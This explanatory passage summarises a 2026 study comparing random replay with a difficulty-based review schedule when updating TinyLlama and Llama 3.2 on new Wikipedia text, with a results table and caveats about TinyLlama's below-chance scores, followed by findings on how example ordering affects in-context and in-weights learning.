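*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective method of reusing old examples while updating finished models with new Wikipedia text. The method brings old examples back sooner when the model predicts them badly than when it predicts them well. The paper compared this with choosing old examples at random, with a target of 20 percent old text in each batch for both methods. The table gives accuracy on questions about the old text.

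| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Old text chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Old text on a review schedule | 49.0% | 51.6% |

The benefit looks much larger in TinyLlama, the smaller model, but some of its scores are suspiciously low. The multiple-choice format normally has four options, so guessing should score about 25 percent. When TinyLlama scored 11.7 percent, it may often have failed to give a usable answer, whatever it remembered. The 5-point difference in the Llama model is easier to interpret. When the researchers always chose the examples that TinyLlama currently predicted worst, its accuracy on questions about the old text was only 27.4 percent, so choosing difficult text does not fully explain the schedule's benefit. These results concern knowledge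 that a model already had, and nobody has shown that the same schedule would help it learn a rare task.

The best arrangement of examples also depends on what the model should learn. Chan and colleagues found that repeating a character within a sequence made the network more likely to learn from context. Huang and colleagues found that putting a rare task's examples into widely separated batches made the task harder to store in the weights. These findings are compatible because the first concerns repetition within a sequence and the second the time between updates. A developer could group a few related examples in each sequence and still spread those sequences evenly through training, though none of these studies tested that combination.
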